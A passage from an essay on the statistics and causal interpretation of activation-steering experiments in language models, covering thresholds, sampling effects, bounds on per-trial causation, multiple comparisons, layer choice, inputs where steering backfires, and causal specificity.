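| 1% | 35.5% | 34.5 |
| 10% | 85.8% | 75.8 |
| 50% | 98.2% | 48.2 |

If prompts differ in their starting probabilities, a constant push will seem to work well on some and hardly at all on others.

The contrast becomes sharper if the researchers always take the most probable token, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did. The model then says "yes" only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 50%, which with this vector requires a starting probability of at least about 1.8%. The vector will therefore always fail on a prompt that starts at 1% and always succeed on one that starts at 2%. It pushes equally hard on every prompt, but the researchers might think it engages a mechanism on only some of them.

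Sampling settings can also change the rate. Software often divides the log-odds by a number called the temperature before it draws a token. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example says "yes" on 0.1% of trials without the vector and 5.2% with it. At a temperature of 2, the same network and vector give rates of about 3% and 19%.

Neurons have a similar threshold. In a simplified model that Rusakov and colleagues describe, a neuron fires when its input exceeds a threshold, and noise makes the input vary around its average. If the threshold is 1, the average input 0.8 and the standard deviation of the noise 0.2, the neuron fires about 16% of the time. Without noise it would never fire. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would raise the rate to about 69% with the same input. A low firing rate can therefore result from a substantial input and a high threshold.

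When the behaviour is a single token, researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording the token's log-odds with and without the vector. Log-odds have no sampling noise, and researchers can use them to tell a moderate shift on every prompt from a large shift on a few. They can also make an effect look more important than it is. An increase of 4 in the log-odds that takes "yes" from 0.01% to 0.5% will almost never change what a user sees. A behaviour that takes several sentences to appear has no single pair of log-odds to compare.

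### What the vector did on a single trial

Comparing how often a behaviour occurs with and without a vector doesn't establish what the vector did on a particular trial. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that steering and patching show how an intervention changes an average over a set of prompts, but that claims about what the model would have done on one prompt under an intervention nobody carried out need stronger evidence. They consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

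In simple cases, researchers can check directly whether a steering vector changed the answer on a given trial. They replay the trial without the vector, using the same random numbers for sampling. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is below the probability of "yes". If that probability is 0.001 without the vector and 0.052 with it, a draw of 0.03 gives "no" without the vector and "yes" with it, so the "yes" on that trial depended on the vector.

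With more than two possible answers, the verdict can depend on how the software uses its random numbers. Suppose the probabilities of "no", "yes" and "unsure" are 60%, 20% and 20% without the vector, and 30%, 42% and 28% with it. One kind of sampler lays the answers end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random number lands. "Yes" then runs from 0.60 to 0.80 without the vector and from 0.30 to 0.72 with it. The vector therefore creates a "yes" on the 30% of trials where the number falls between 0.30 and 0.60, and removes one on the 8% where it falls between 0.72 and 0.80.

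Another kind of sampler adds a separate random number to the log-probability of each answer and picks the highest total. Because the vector makes "yes" more likely relative to both alternatives, it never removes a "yes" with this sampler, and it creates one on 22% of trials. Both samplers produce exactly the same rates, so the difference between them is not evidence about the network. Paired runs are also less informative for long texts, because once the two runs have chosen different words, the same random numbers apply to different choices.

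Researchers who have only the two rates can still limit the possibilities. Let p₁ be the rate with the vector and p₀ the rate without it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the share of trials on which the behaviour would appear with the vector and would not appear without it. It must satisfy

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The PNS can't exceed p₁, because the behaviour has to appear with the vector. It also can't exceed 1 − p₀, because the behaviour has to be absent without the vector. It must be at least p₁ − p₀, because the vector has to account for the whole increase.

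If the success rate is 20% with the vector and 0% without it, both limits are 20%, and none of the successes would have happened without the vector. If the rates are 42% and 20%, the lower limit is 22% and the upper limit is 42%. Experiments on concept injection have produced rates of about this size, so the gap between the limits matters in practice. The table shows what the trials would look like at each limit.

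| What would happen on the trial | PNS at its lowest | PNS at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour appears with or without the vector | 20% | 0% |
| It appears only with the vector | 22% | 42% |
| It appears only without the vector | 0% | 20% |
| It never appears | 58% | 38% |

At the upper limit, the vector would prevent the behaviour on every trial where it would otherwise have occurred. That is extreme, but steering does backfire on some inputs, so researchers can't assume that the true value is the lowest one. The increase from 20% to 42% is slightly larger than the one from 0% to 20%, but it leaves more doubt about individual successes, because the vector may have caused only about half of them.

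"Necessary" here means only that this trial would have gone differently without the vector. Another vector, or a change in the prompt, might also have produced the same behaviour.

### What zero false positives can establish

A measured rate of 0% is also only an estimate. If the true false-positive rate were 3%, researchers would see no false positives in 100 trials about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. They can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. With zero false positives in n trials, this upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a false positive.

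If the false-positive rate is 3%, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for a success rate of 20% could be as low as 17%. The success rate is also uncertain, since 20 successes in 100 independent trials are compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%. That whole range is above 3%, so an effect remains, but a claim that the model "never" shows the behaviour without the vector would need many more control trials.

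### Choosing the best layer and strength

Researchers seldom know beforehand where to add a vector or how strongly, so they try many combinations. This makes the best result look better than it is. Suppose they test 50 combinations of layer and strength with 50 trials each, and the true rate of the behaviour is 5% in all of them. Any one combination has about a 3.8% chance of six or more successes, which is a rate of at least 12%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

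1 − (1 − 0.038)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.85

With that probability, the best combination will appear to more than double the true rate, even though the choice of layer and strength makes no difference. There is a 45% chance that its observed rate will reach 14%.

The usual remedy is to use some of the prompts to find the best layer and strength, then measure the effect of that setting on prompts that played no part in the search. In the example, the chosen combination would show about 5% on the new prompts. Researchers need new prompts as well as new seeds, because the search may have found a setting that happens to suit the old prompts. The control trials should use the new prompts too, so that both rates are measured under the same conditions.

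Testing the chosen setting on held-out prompts gives a fair estimate of its true rate, but another setting may be better. With only 50 trials per combination, a setting with a true rate of 20% can easily score lower than one with a true rate of 15%. Using more prompts for the search makes the choice more reliable but leaves fewer for measuring the result.

Researchers who can't spare any prompts can require stronger evidence instead. The simplest way, which Asiaee recommends for scans over many components, is to divide the accepted chance of error by the number of candidates. With a 5% chance of error and 50 combinations, each combination must pass at the 0.1% level. It would then need nine successes in 50 trials, or 18%, for the researchers to conclude that its true rate was above 5%. If they had tested only that combination, six successes would have been enough.

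### Results that researchers check as they go

Stopping an experiment when the result looks good causes a similar problem. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of trials in advance. If someone tests for an effect at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, is designed for experiments of this kind. The researcher states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and gives each trial a score between 0 and 1. The method then estimates the average score with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true average however often the researcher checks the results. For steering, each pair of runs with and without the vector could score 1 if the behaviour appears only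 with the vector, −1 if it appears only without it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores estimates p₁ − p₀, and the method can be used once the scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A basic interval for n trials, with a chance of error δ, extends on either side of the measured average by

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05 and 100 trials, the interval extends about 14 percentage points each way. To allow for repeated checks, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²) after n trials, so that the error probabilities sum to δ. The interval then extends about 26 points each way after 100 trials, and still extends 7 after 2,000.

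A second version, which Asiaee takes from earlier work in statistics, gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It treats each candidate value m for the true average as a claim to bet against. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money, and each trial multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 + λ(B − m)

where B is the score and λ sets the size of the bet. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. To test a success rate of 5% with λ = 0.5, each success multiplies the capital by 1.475 and each failure by 0.975. After 11 successes in 55 trials the gambler would have about 24 units, and the researcher could reject 5% as the true rate. The actual method adjusts λ as results come in, and its interval contains every value of m that the gambler has not yet beaten.

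Asiaee tested both versions on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing it with simplified copies that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial replaced some of those units' activations with values from another image, made the matching change in the simplified copy, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. For one copy with 256 units, the betting version needed 64 trials to establish agreement of at least 90%, while the basic version needed 1,141. In a paired comparison of two other copies, the measured difference was 3.3 points. The basic interval extended 6.7 points each way and so included zero, but the betting interval extended only 1.6 and excluded it. When Asiaee checked results every ten trials and stopped as soon as an interval excluded a chosen value, the intervals from both versions still contained the true average at least as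 often as guaranteed.

Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Asiaee ran the model on altered prompts, restored a few attention heads to their activations from the original prompts, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name came back. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of it, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. After 2,000 trials, the basic intervals extended about 7 points each way and the betting intervals about half a point. To keep scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee counted a restoration that made the preference worse as 0, so the average could be high even if restoring the heads did harm on some trials.

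Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions they expect to fail. The method allows this if they weight each result, so that a result from an intervention sampled twice as often as planned counts half as much. In Asiaee's tests, concentrating on expected failures saved no trials when the aim was to confirm good agreement. In one borderline case, ordinary sampling needed a median of 1,217 trials, while a sampler that kept shifting towards past failures needed 3,800.

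Asiaee states that the method assesses only how precisely researchers have measured an average, not whether the proposed mechanism is the right one. The average also applies only to a particular range of interventions. The simplified network with 256 units agreed with the original on 99.0% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but on 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

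## How effects change with strength, layer and input

A success rate applies to one steering strength, one layer and one set of prompts. It usually changes when researchers vary any of these, and it can fall to zero. Woodward's account allows for this because invariance and stability come in degrees. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight it carries until the weight is heavy enough to deform it. Within that range, the weight is still a cause of the spring's length, and anyone can change the length by changing the weight.

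Changing the steering strength tests invariance, because it sets the same variable to different values, while changing the prompt tests stability. Changing the layer tests neither, because the residual streams at layers 5 and 20 are different variables. If a vector works at layer 20 but fails at layer 5, the researcher has tested two possible causes and found that one of them has an effect.

Both real mechanisms and artefacts can produce effects that appear only above a certain intervention strength, at a few layers and on some inputs. To tell them apart, researchers need a pattern they would expect from one but not the other.

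### Steering strength

A steering vector is the difference between the average activations on positive and negative examples, so it has a natural unit of strength. Adding it at a strength of 1 moves the negative average exactly to the positive one, and a strength of 6 moves it six times as far. Researchers who rescale the vector to a standard length lose this unit, but they can instead measure strength in standard deviations of ordinary inputs' activations along the vector, as *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) does.

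If an effect appears only at a strength well above 1, it may come from something the vector contains in small amounts. The shop's "urgency" vector had no effect at a strength of 2 but worked at 6. Suppose that 25% of the urgent messages in the engineers' sample asked for refunds, compared with 5% of the calm ones. The vector would then contain a fifth of the difference between a refund request and any other message. At a strength of 2, it would add 0.4 of that difference. At 6, it would add 1.2 times that difference, about as much as a real refund request, while adding six times the average difference between urgent and calm messages.

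For small enough changes, a smooth network responds in proportion, so doubling the strength of a steering vector doubles the change in an answer's log-odds, and subtracting the vector reverses the change. Researchers can therefore test whether a vector represents a scale, from less of a trait to more, by both adding and subtracting it. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes such a test on a questionnaire about moral values, using a vector built from a single contrast between loyalty and betrayal. If the effect had been linear, subtracting the vector would have lowered the loyalty score by 5.7, but the score rose by 1.0. In two Qwen models, steering in either direction made the scores for all five moral values almost equal. Steering would produce this pattern if the vector merely disrupted the answers instead of moving them along a loyalty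 scale.

The choice of measure can make a response appear to have a threshold. Researchers often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far an intervention changes the output probabilities. For small changes, it grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the divergence to a quarter even if the network responds linearly. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, pushed activations in 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128, and a formula based on the squared strength closely predicted the measured divergence. A flat start on a graph of KL divergence is therefore not evidence of a threshold. Log-odds and the distance that later activations move are better guides because both grow in proportion to the strength when the response is linear.

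### How networks absorb small changes

Some thresholds are real. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* used pairs of texts that differed only in their last token. It recorded GPT-2 Large's early-layer activation at that token for each text, then moved gradually from one activation to the other and measured the output. The output changed steadily for some pairs, but for others it hardly changed at first, then switched abruptly and stayed almost constant. These flat stretches, called activation plateaus, became flatter as the number of layers between the change and the measurement increased. Holding the output of the feed-forward blocks constant removed the plateaus, while holding the output of attention constant made little difference.

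Networks acquire this resistance during training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that models with random weights lack stable regions, and that the boundaries between regions are sharper in models that are larger or trained for longer. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports plateaus around activations the model computed from text, but none around random points drawn from the same distribution.

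A steering threshold may therefore show only that the activation has left its plateau, which a vector for any concept would have to achieve. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for resistance that depends on the direction of the push. They turned an early activation towards a chosen direction until the later layers responded strongly, then repeated this with mixtures of two directions. If a and b are the pushes needed along each direction alone, and x and y are the two parts of a mixture that is just strong enough, the results fit the equation

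(x/a)ᵖ + (y/b)ᵖ = 1

When p = 2 and both directions need a push of the same size, an even mixture of them also needs a push of that size, so the network is reacting only to the size of the change. When p is larger, mixtures need a bigger push than pure directions. This would be expected if the network let through changes that resemble its own concepts and suppressed other changes.

The median p was 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", compared with about 2.0 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired texts. The result for contrasting prompts held up in six models, but the effect is small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture needs a push only about 5% bigger than a pure direction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the network's real concepts would give higher values, because the directions from contrasting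 prompts only approximate those concepts. In a toy network whose concepts they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4. They also warn that some directions with a high p do not otherwise behave like concepts.

A researcher who finds a threshold can look for its source by recording log-odds at small steps in strength below it. If the log-odds rise steadily, the network was already responding, and the threshold comes from the choice of output token. If they stay flat, the researcher can try vectors for unrelated concepts at the same layer. A threshold common to all of them probably reflects the network's general resistance to steering. If the mechanism adds up evidence for one concept, a prompt that already hints at that concept should reduce the strength needed. The researcher needs the log-odds for this test too, because the hint may also make the answer more likely before any steering.

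### Why effects rise and then collapse

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what should happen as the strength increases in a simplified language model. The model has learned its training data perfectly, and each concept is just a set of words. If p(z) is the ordinary probability of the next word z, its probability under steering is proportional to

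p(z) × e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the positive examples minus its average in the negative ones. Suppose researchers steer towards joy, and M is 0 for "table", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic". If these are the only possible words, the probabilities change as follows:

| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% |
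| 2 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 90.3% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 19.6% | 79.9% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 100.0% |

As the intervention gets stronger, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls because "ecstatic" displaces it, while the total probability of joyful words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Someone who measured only "happy" would wrongly conclude that the effect collapses at high strength.

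Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven real models. At each strength they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present in each answer. The concept's presence mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. In the exceptions, punctuation marks sometimes became the most probable tokens and the text became incoherent. Steering in either direction made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. This damage grew roughly with the square of the strength at small strengths and levelled off at very large ones.

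The effect levels off because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before converting it into probabilities. When α is huge, αv is far larger than everything else in the stream, so after rescaling only the direction of v remains and the output no longer depends on the prompt. At a strength of 200, steering towards joy gave high probabilities to words such as "happiness" and "ecstatic", and steering towards depression favoured "sadness" and "despair". The last step of the network produces these words when it converts the vector into text, so they could appear even if nothing in the network used the vector in computations about joy. Researchers can detect this by changing the question and checking whether the steered answers change with it.

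Some mechanisms should also produce effects that rise and then fall as steering strength increases. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics while it explained something, and counted how often it interrupted itself and restarted with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". This never happened in 7,892 trials without steering. With steering, the rate peaked at 2.7%, at a strength slightly below the one that typically spoiled the first attempt. The rate was lower under weak steering because the model had little to correct, and under strong steering because it kept repeating itself. Any process that detects errors and restarts would produce such a peak, including one that only reads the off-topic text the model has already written. McKenzie and colleagues found that restarting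 depended largely on that text, since the unsteered model also corrected itself when they gave it an off-topic opening.

Their results also show a drawback of using one strength for every vector, which is that it was too weak for some vectors and too strong for others. When they adjusted the strength for each vector separately, the rate of restarts was 7.4%. Averaging across vectors can also hide the shape of the response. If ten vectors each switch a behaviour on abruptly, but at different strengths, their average rises gradually. Plotting each vector separately can show whether there is a threshold.

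### Reading a layer profile

Researchers have to make steering strengths comparable before they compare layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* notes that the lengths of raw steering vectors vary more than a hundredfold across layers, so multiplying each by the same α would make the intervention negligible at some layers and enormous at others.

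Even with comparable doses, an effect that peaks at one layer has several possible explanations. The network may represent the concept there, or the parts that read the concept may come soon afterwards. The vector built at that layer may also be better than those built at other layers.

To choose the layer at which to add a concept, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the activations. This assumes that the best layer for adding a concept is the one where it is easiest to detect. Sometimes probe accuracy doesn't distinguish between layers. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), probes were perfectly accurate at every candidate layer from 10 to 23, so the experimenters chose the middle of the range.

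Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared probing and steering for emotions such as joy and anger in three models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes worked best at layer 27, the last, and steering worked best at layer 20. At layer 27, the joy vector had no more effect than a random one. The best layers for probing and steering were 25 and 15 in Phi-4-Multimodal, and 10 and 19 in MiniCPM-o.

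The headline 26-fold difference in effect is between steering at four middle layers and steering at layer 27 alone. When a single middle layer was compared with layer 27, the difference was about sevenfold, and the confidence interval for the middle layer just included zero. In a larger sweep, the strongest single-layer effect for joy was also at that middle layer. The result for MiniCPM-o is less certain. Adding the joy vector at four of its layers had no clear effect, so a peak in its steering curve may be partly noise.

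Wang and colleagues suggest that steering needs a layer where the concept is already detectable but enough of the network remains to act on it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion typically entered the model's 50 most likely candidates at layer 23, which would make layer 27 too late. Their formula based on this idea predicted the best steering layer exactly in Qwen2.5-Omni and to within one layer in Phi-4, but missed by nine layers in MiniCPM-o. The two successes are weak evidence for the idea because the formula has two thresholds, and both were fitted separately to each model.

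For factual answers, the best layers can be much later. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered models towards particular one-word answers on tasks such as naming the country of a capital city. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering had no effect at the middle layer but worked at about layer 22. Billa predicted the good layers with the logit lens, which applies the network's final conversion step to an earlier layer to see what word it would give. Steering was more effective at layers where the logit lens recovered the right answers better, with a pooled correlation of 0.78. Both quantities rise with depth, and controlling for depth reduced the correlation to 0.51.

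Gemma-2-2B represented some of these answers many layers before steering could use them. On sequences such as the days of the week, a small trained network recovered more than 90% of the answers from layer 5, while the logit lens recovered none before layer 18. A late peak in the steering effect can therefore mark the layer where the output step can decode the answer, rather than where the answer first appears. It can also occur because the vector does little more than promote a particular word. For example, near the end of the network, the average difference between prompts answered "Paris" and other prompts may mostly raise the probability of the token "Paris".

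### Separating extraction from injection

Wang and colleagues and Billa both built a new vector at every layer where they steered. The layer the vector came from therefore changed together with the layer it was added to, so we can't tell from their layer profiles which one mattered. Researchers can separate the two by building vectors at several layers and adding each vector at every one of those layers. In the invented results below, the usual experiment covers only the first three rows, where we would expect the same results whether the source layer or the injection layer mattered.

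| Vector built at layer | Added at layer | Success rate if only the vector's source matters | Success rate if only the place of injection matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 30 | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 5% | 40% |
| 30 | 20 | 10% | 40% |

McKenzie and colleagues took directions learned at layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B and added them at layer 33, because this gave better results. The best layer for adding a direction is therefore not always the layer where it was learned.

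Failures in the last four rows would be harder to interpret than successes. A network may encode the same concept differently at different layers, so a vector that works at layer 10 could be meaningless at layer 20. Researchers can test for this by adding the vector at layer 10, recording the average change it produces at layer 20, and then adding that change directly at layer 20 in fresh runs. If the recorded change works at layer 20 and the original vector doesn't, the two layers probably encode the concept differently.

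Similar effects across layers don't prove that a single mechanism is responsible. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve a model's reasoning and found that vectors at different layers performed about equally well. The change that an early vector produced in later layers was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers, which suggests that it had not simply turned into them as it passed through the network. The paper concluded that steering at different layers relied on different mechanisms.

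Later layers can also undo a change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a vector added at one layer shifted the activations there, but the shift faded within a few layers and the behaviour stayed the same. Adding vectors across a range of layers did affect the output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. A vector can therefore fail to change behaviour even when it is added at a layer where the network represents the concept.

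Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*) found that the best layer for steering was nearly the same for many different behaviours. They chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. If steering peaks at the same layer whatever the concept, that layer is probably where the network is most sensitive to added vectors in general. To find where the network represents a particular concept, researchers can patch activations layer by layer from a prompt that contains the concept into a similar one that doesn't. Patching uses activations from ordinary prompts, so the results don't depend on how a steering vector was built.

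### Inputs on which steering backfires

Tan and colleagues (2024) also showed how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. Whether steering worked depended mainly on the target behaviour, and some behaviours hardly responded at all. On many individual questions, the steering vector made the intended answer less likely.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 towards 36 behaviours, such as accepting changes to its goals. They tested each vector on 500 multiple-choice questions, measuring how far it shifted the model's preference towards the answer that matched the behaviour and away from the one that didn't. They repeated this with vectors built from seven kinds of training prompt. Every kind had a positive effect on average, but shifted the preference in the wrong direction on between 29%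 and 43% of questions. For individual behaviours, the figure ranged from 3% to 50%.

Braun and colleagues compared the model's scores for its possible answers rather than the answers it picked, so these failures are not sampling noise. The percentages count any shift in the wrong direction as a failure, however small. A vector with no consistent effect, whose shifts were scattered evenly around zero, would move 50% of samples the wrong way. If the shifts follow a bell curve, a failure rate of one third means that the average shift is about 0.4 standard deviations above zero, and a rate of 3% means that it is about 1.9 above.

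One property of the training examples that predicted how well a behaviour would respond was how closely the differences between matching and non-matching answers agreed in direction. When they agreed more closely, the effects were larger and fewer samples moved the wrong way. Suppose one pair of answers differs by (1, 0) and another by (−0.8, 0.6). The average difference, (0.1, 0.3), is more than 70 degrees from both, so a vector built from these pairs represents neither well.

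Steering was also more reliable when the vector separated the two sets of activations well. Braun and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the distance between the two averages along the vector by the typical spread within each set. If the averages are 2 units apart, a spread of 0.5 gives a separation of 4 and the sets hardly overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a separation of 1 and they overlap heavily. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the network represents a behaviour.

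That explanation fits the results, but agreement and separation would also be high if the examples shared an accidental feature. If every matching answer began with "Yes", for example, the differences would agree very well, but the vector might only promote "Yes". The comparison between kinds of training prompt partly guards against this. Vectors made from different kinds of prompt for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They still performed similarly, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on how the prompts were phrased, at least in this one model and layer.

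Some methods are also unstable across models. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two of these methods take a vector from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and insert it into a prompt without demonstrations. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and a task vector is a copy of the whole residual stream at one layer. Function vectors with standard settings recovered at least 90% of the model's accuracy with five demonstrations in 20% of combinations of model and task, and in 52% after a long search for better settings. Task vectors did so in 35%.

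The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and one model's training stages, but found nothing that explained the differences. Their results show that it is risky to infer from a few models that a method has found something common to all models, but they do not cover contrastive steering vectors like Braun's.

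### Variation that a measurable factor predicts

Geneticists are used to causes that work only in some cases. A gene variant's penetrance is the share of people with the variant who develop the associated trait, and it is called incomplete when it is below 100%. In the most common form of hereditary haemochromatosis, people with two copies of a variant of the HFE gene tend to absorb too much iron, but only some of them develop organ damage. Men develop it more often than women, partly because women lose iron through menstruation. Doctors can prevent the damage by removing blood regularly.

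The variant has an effect even though some carriers stay healthy. It causes damage by building up iron, so anything that removes iron should protect carriers, and it does. Iron loss is a moderator, a factor that changes the size of a cause's effect. Being male also helps predict damage, but it explains the difference only through factors like iron loss, and some of the variation between carriers remains unexplained.

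Agreement between training examples is a predictor of roughly the same kind as sex. It indicates which behaviours will respond to steering, without revealing what goes wrong on a particular question. Shafran and Geva looked for factors that vary from prompt to prompt. They studied 50 concepts in four models and measured each concept by the total probability of words that express it. For a small push, the change in that probability is the strength multiplied by

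capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- Capacity measures how much a push along the vector changes the scores of the model's possible next tokens, whichever tokens those are.
- Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50%, about 0.1 when q is 1%, and 0.01 when q is 0.01%.
- Alignment is the correlation between the tokens that the push favours and the tokens that express the concept. It can be negative, in which case the vector suppresses the concept.

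Researchers can calculate capacity, responsiveness and alignment from the network before steering it. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. The same vector could have positive alignment on some prompts, where it promoted its concept, and negative alignment on others, where it suppressed the concept. This may account for some of the shifts in the wrong direction that Braun and colleagues found, although the two groups tested different models and concepts.

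Responsiveness also limits what steering can do without damaging the text. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the model's top 2.5%. Random vectors showed the same pattern. A vector may therefore fail on a prompt simply because the concept's words would not fit in a sensible reply.

These factors are less informative about mechanisms than they may seem. For a very small push, calculus guarantees that their product equals the effect, so it would predict success for any vector, whatever the vector represented. It is more interesting that the factors still predict effects at usable strengths, and that the network's sensitivity is concentrated in a few dozen directions, around 1% of those available. Those directions change with the context. It is still not known why a vector for trust would promote trust on one prompt and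 suppress it on another.

Researchers who propose a mechanism should be able to say which feature of a prompt determines whether the intervention works. Suppose a vector works on 20% of prompts, and the proposed mechanism requires the prompt to mention a person. Researchers could divide new prompts by whether they mention someone, and might find a success rate of 65% on the quarter that do and 5% on the rest. They could then add a person to prompts that lacked one and see whether the rate rose. This distinguishes a feature that changes the vector's effect from one that merely accompanies such a feature. Researchers should name the feature in advance, because a search through enough features will find one that seems to separate successes from failures, just as a search through enough layers and strengths will find a setting that seems to work.

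### Can a narrow relation explain anything?

A critic might accept that a vector has an effect at one layer, over a small range of strengths and on a quarter of prompts, but still argue that this explains very little. On this view, explanations should be general, and a relation with so many restrictions looks more like a description of one experiment.

Woodward replies that explaining something means being able to say how it would have been different if its causes had been different. A relation that holds only within a limited range, like the spring's, lets us do this without being a universal law. A relation with a wider range covers more of these possible differences and so gives a better explanation, but there is no cutoff below which a narrow relation explains nothing.

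The reply is convincing, but it also shows that the range should include values the concept takes on ordinary inputs. A relation that holds only at six times the natural difference between positive and negative examples is no evidence of what the concept does on ordinary inputs, because it never takes those values there. A narrower relation, holding only between strengths of 0.5 and 1.5, may explain far more of the network's ordinary behaviour.

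A narrow effect can even support a mechanism if the mechanism predicts where the effect should stop. The shop's engineers thought that five attention heads in layer 22 made the model offer a human agent. If they were right, the vector should still work if added between layers 21 and 22, just before those heads read the stream. If the offers depend instead on the feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 21, which detect refund requests, the vector should fail there, because those parts have already run.

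## Whether the effect depends on what the vector represents

To test whether a vector's effect depends on the concept it is named after, researchers have to change the concept, not just the strength, the layer or the prompt. Suppose they add vectors for oceans, bread and love at the same layer. If the model's output is then about oceans, bread and love respectively, its behaviour depends on what each vector represents. If the output is "something feels odd" in all three cases, the vectors are interchangeable, and a vector for another concept, such as bicycles, might have the same effect.

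When each vector brings out its own concept, the choice of vector determines which concept appears in the network's output. Interchangeable vectors also change the output, but only by turning an effect on or off, so it doesn't matter which one is used.

### Two kinds of specificity

According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), a maximally specific cause has several states, like the keys of a typewriter, and each state produces one distinct effect or close to it. Woodward's definition requires only that the same state of the cause nearly always has the same effect, that few states share an effect, and that setting the cause can produce most states of the effect.

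Woodward also calls a cause specific if it has only one effect. Smoking is not specific in this sense because it causes many diseases. Pharmacologists call a drug selective if it acts on its target and little else, so selectivity is a convenient name for this second kind of specificity. A set of vectors that made a model name the right concept every time but also ruined its arithmetic would be specific in the first sense but not selective.

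Biologists draw a related distinction between instructive and permissive causes. A single protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part, but it only permits the process to start, because the cells already contain the instructions for building that part. Woodward suggested that instructive causes are the more specific ones. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) tests this idea on a simple model of development and concludes that comparing the specificity of two causes doesn't capture the distinction. Calcott looks instead at how they interact. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* replies that two measures of specificity used together can capture it.

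A radio shows why the interaction matters. Its dial selects the station only when the power is on, so someone who tested the dial only with the power off would wrongly conclude that it had no specific effect. In a steering experiment, a prompt could work like the power switch, because it might determine how strongly the vectors affect the output without favouring any concept itself.

### Measuring specificity

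Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, propose measuring specificity as the mutual information between a cause that the researcher sets and its effect:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

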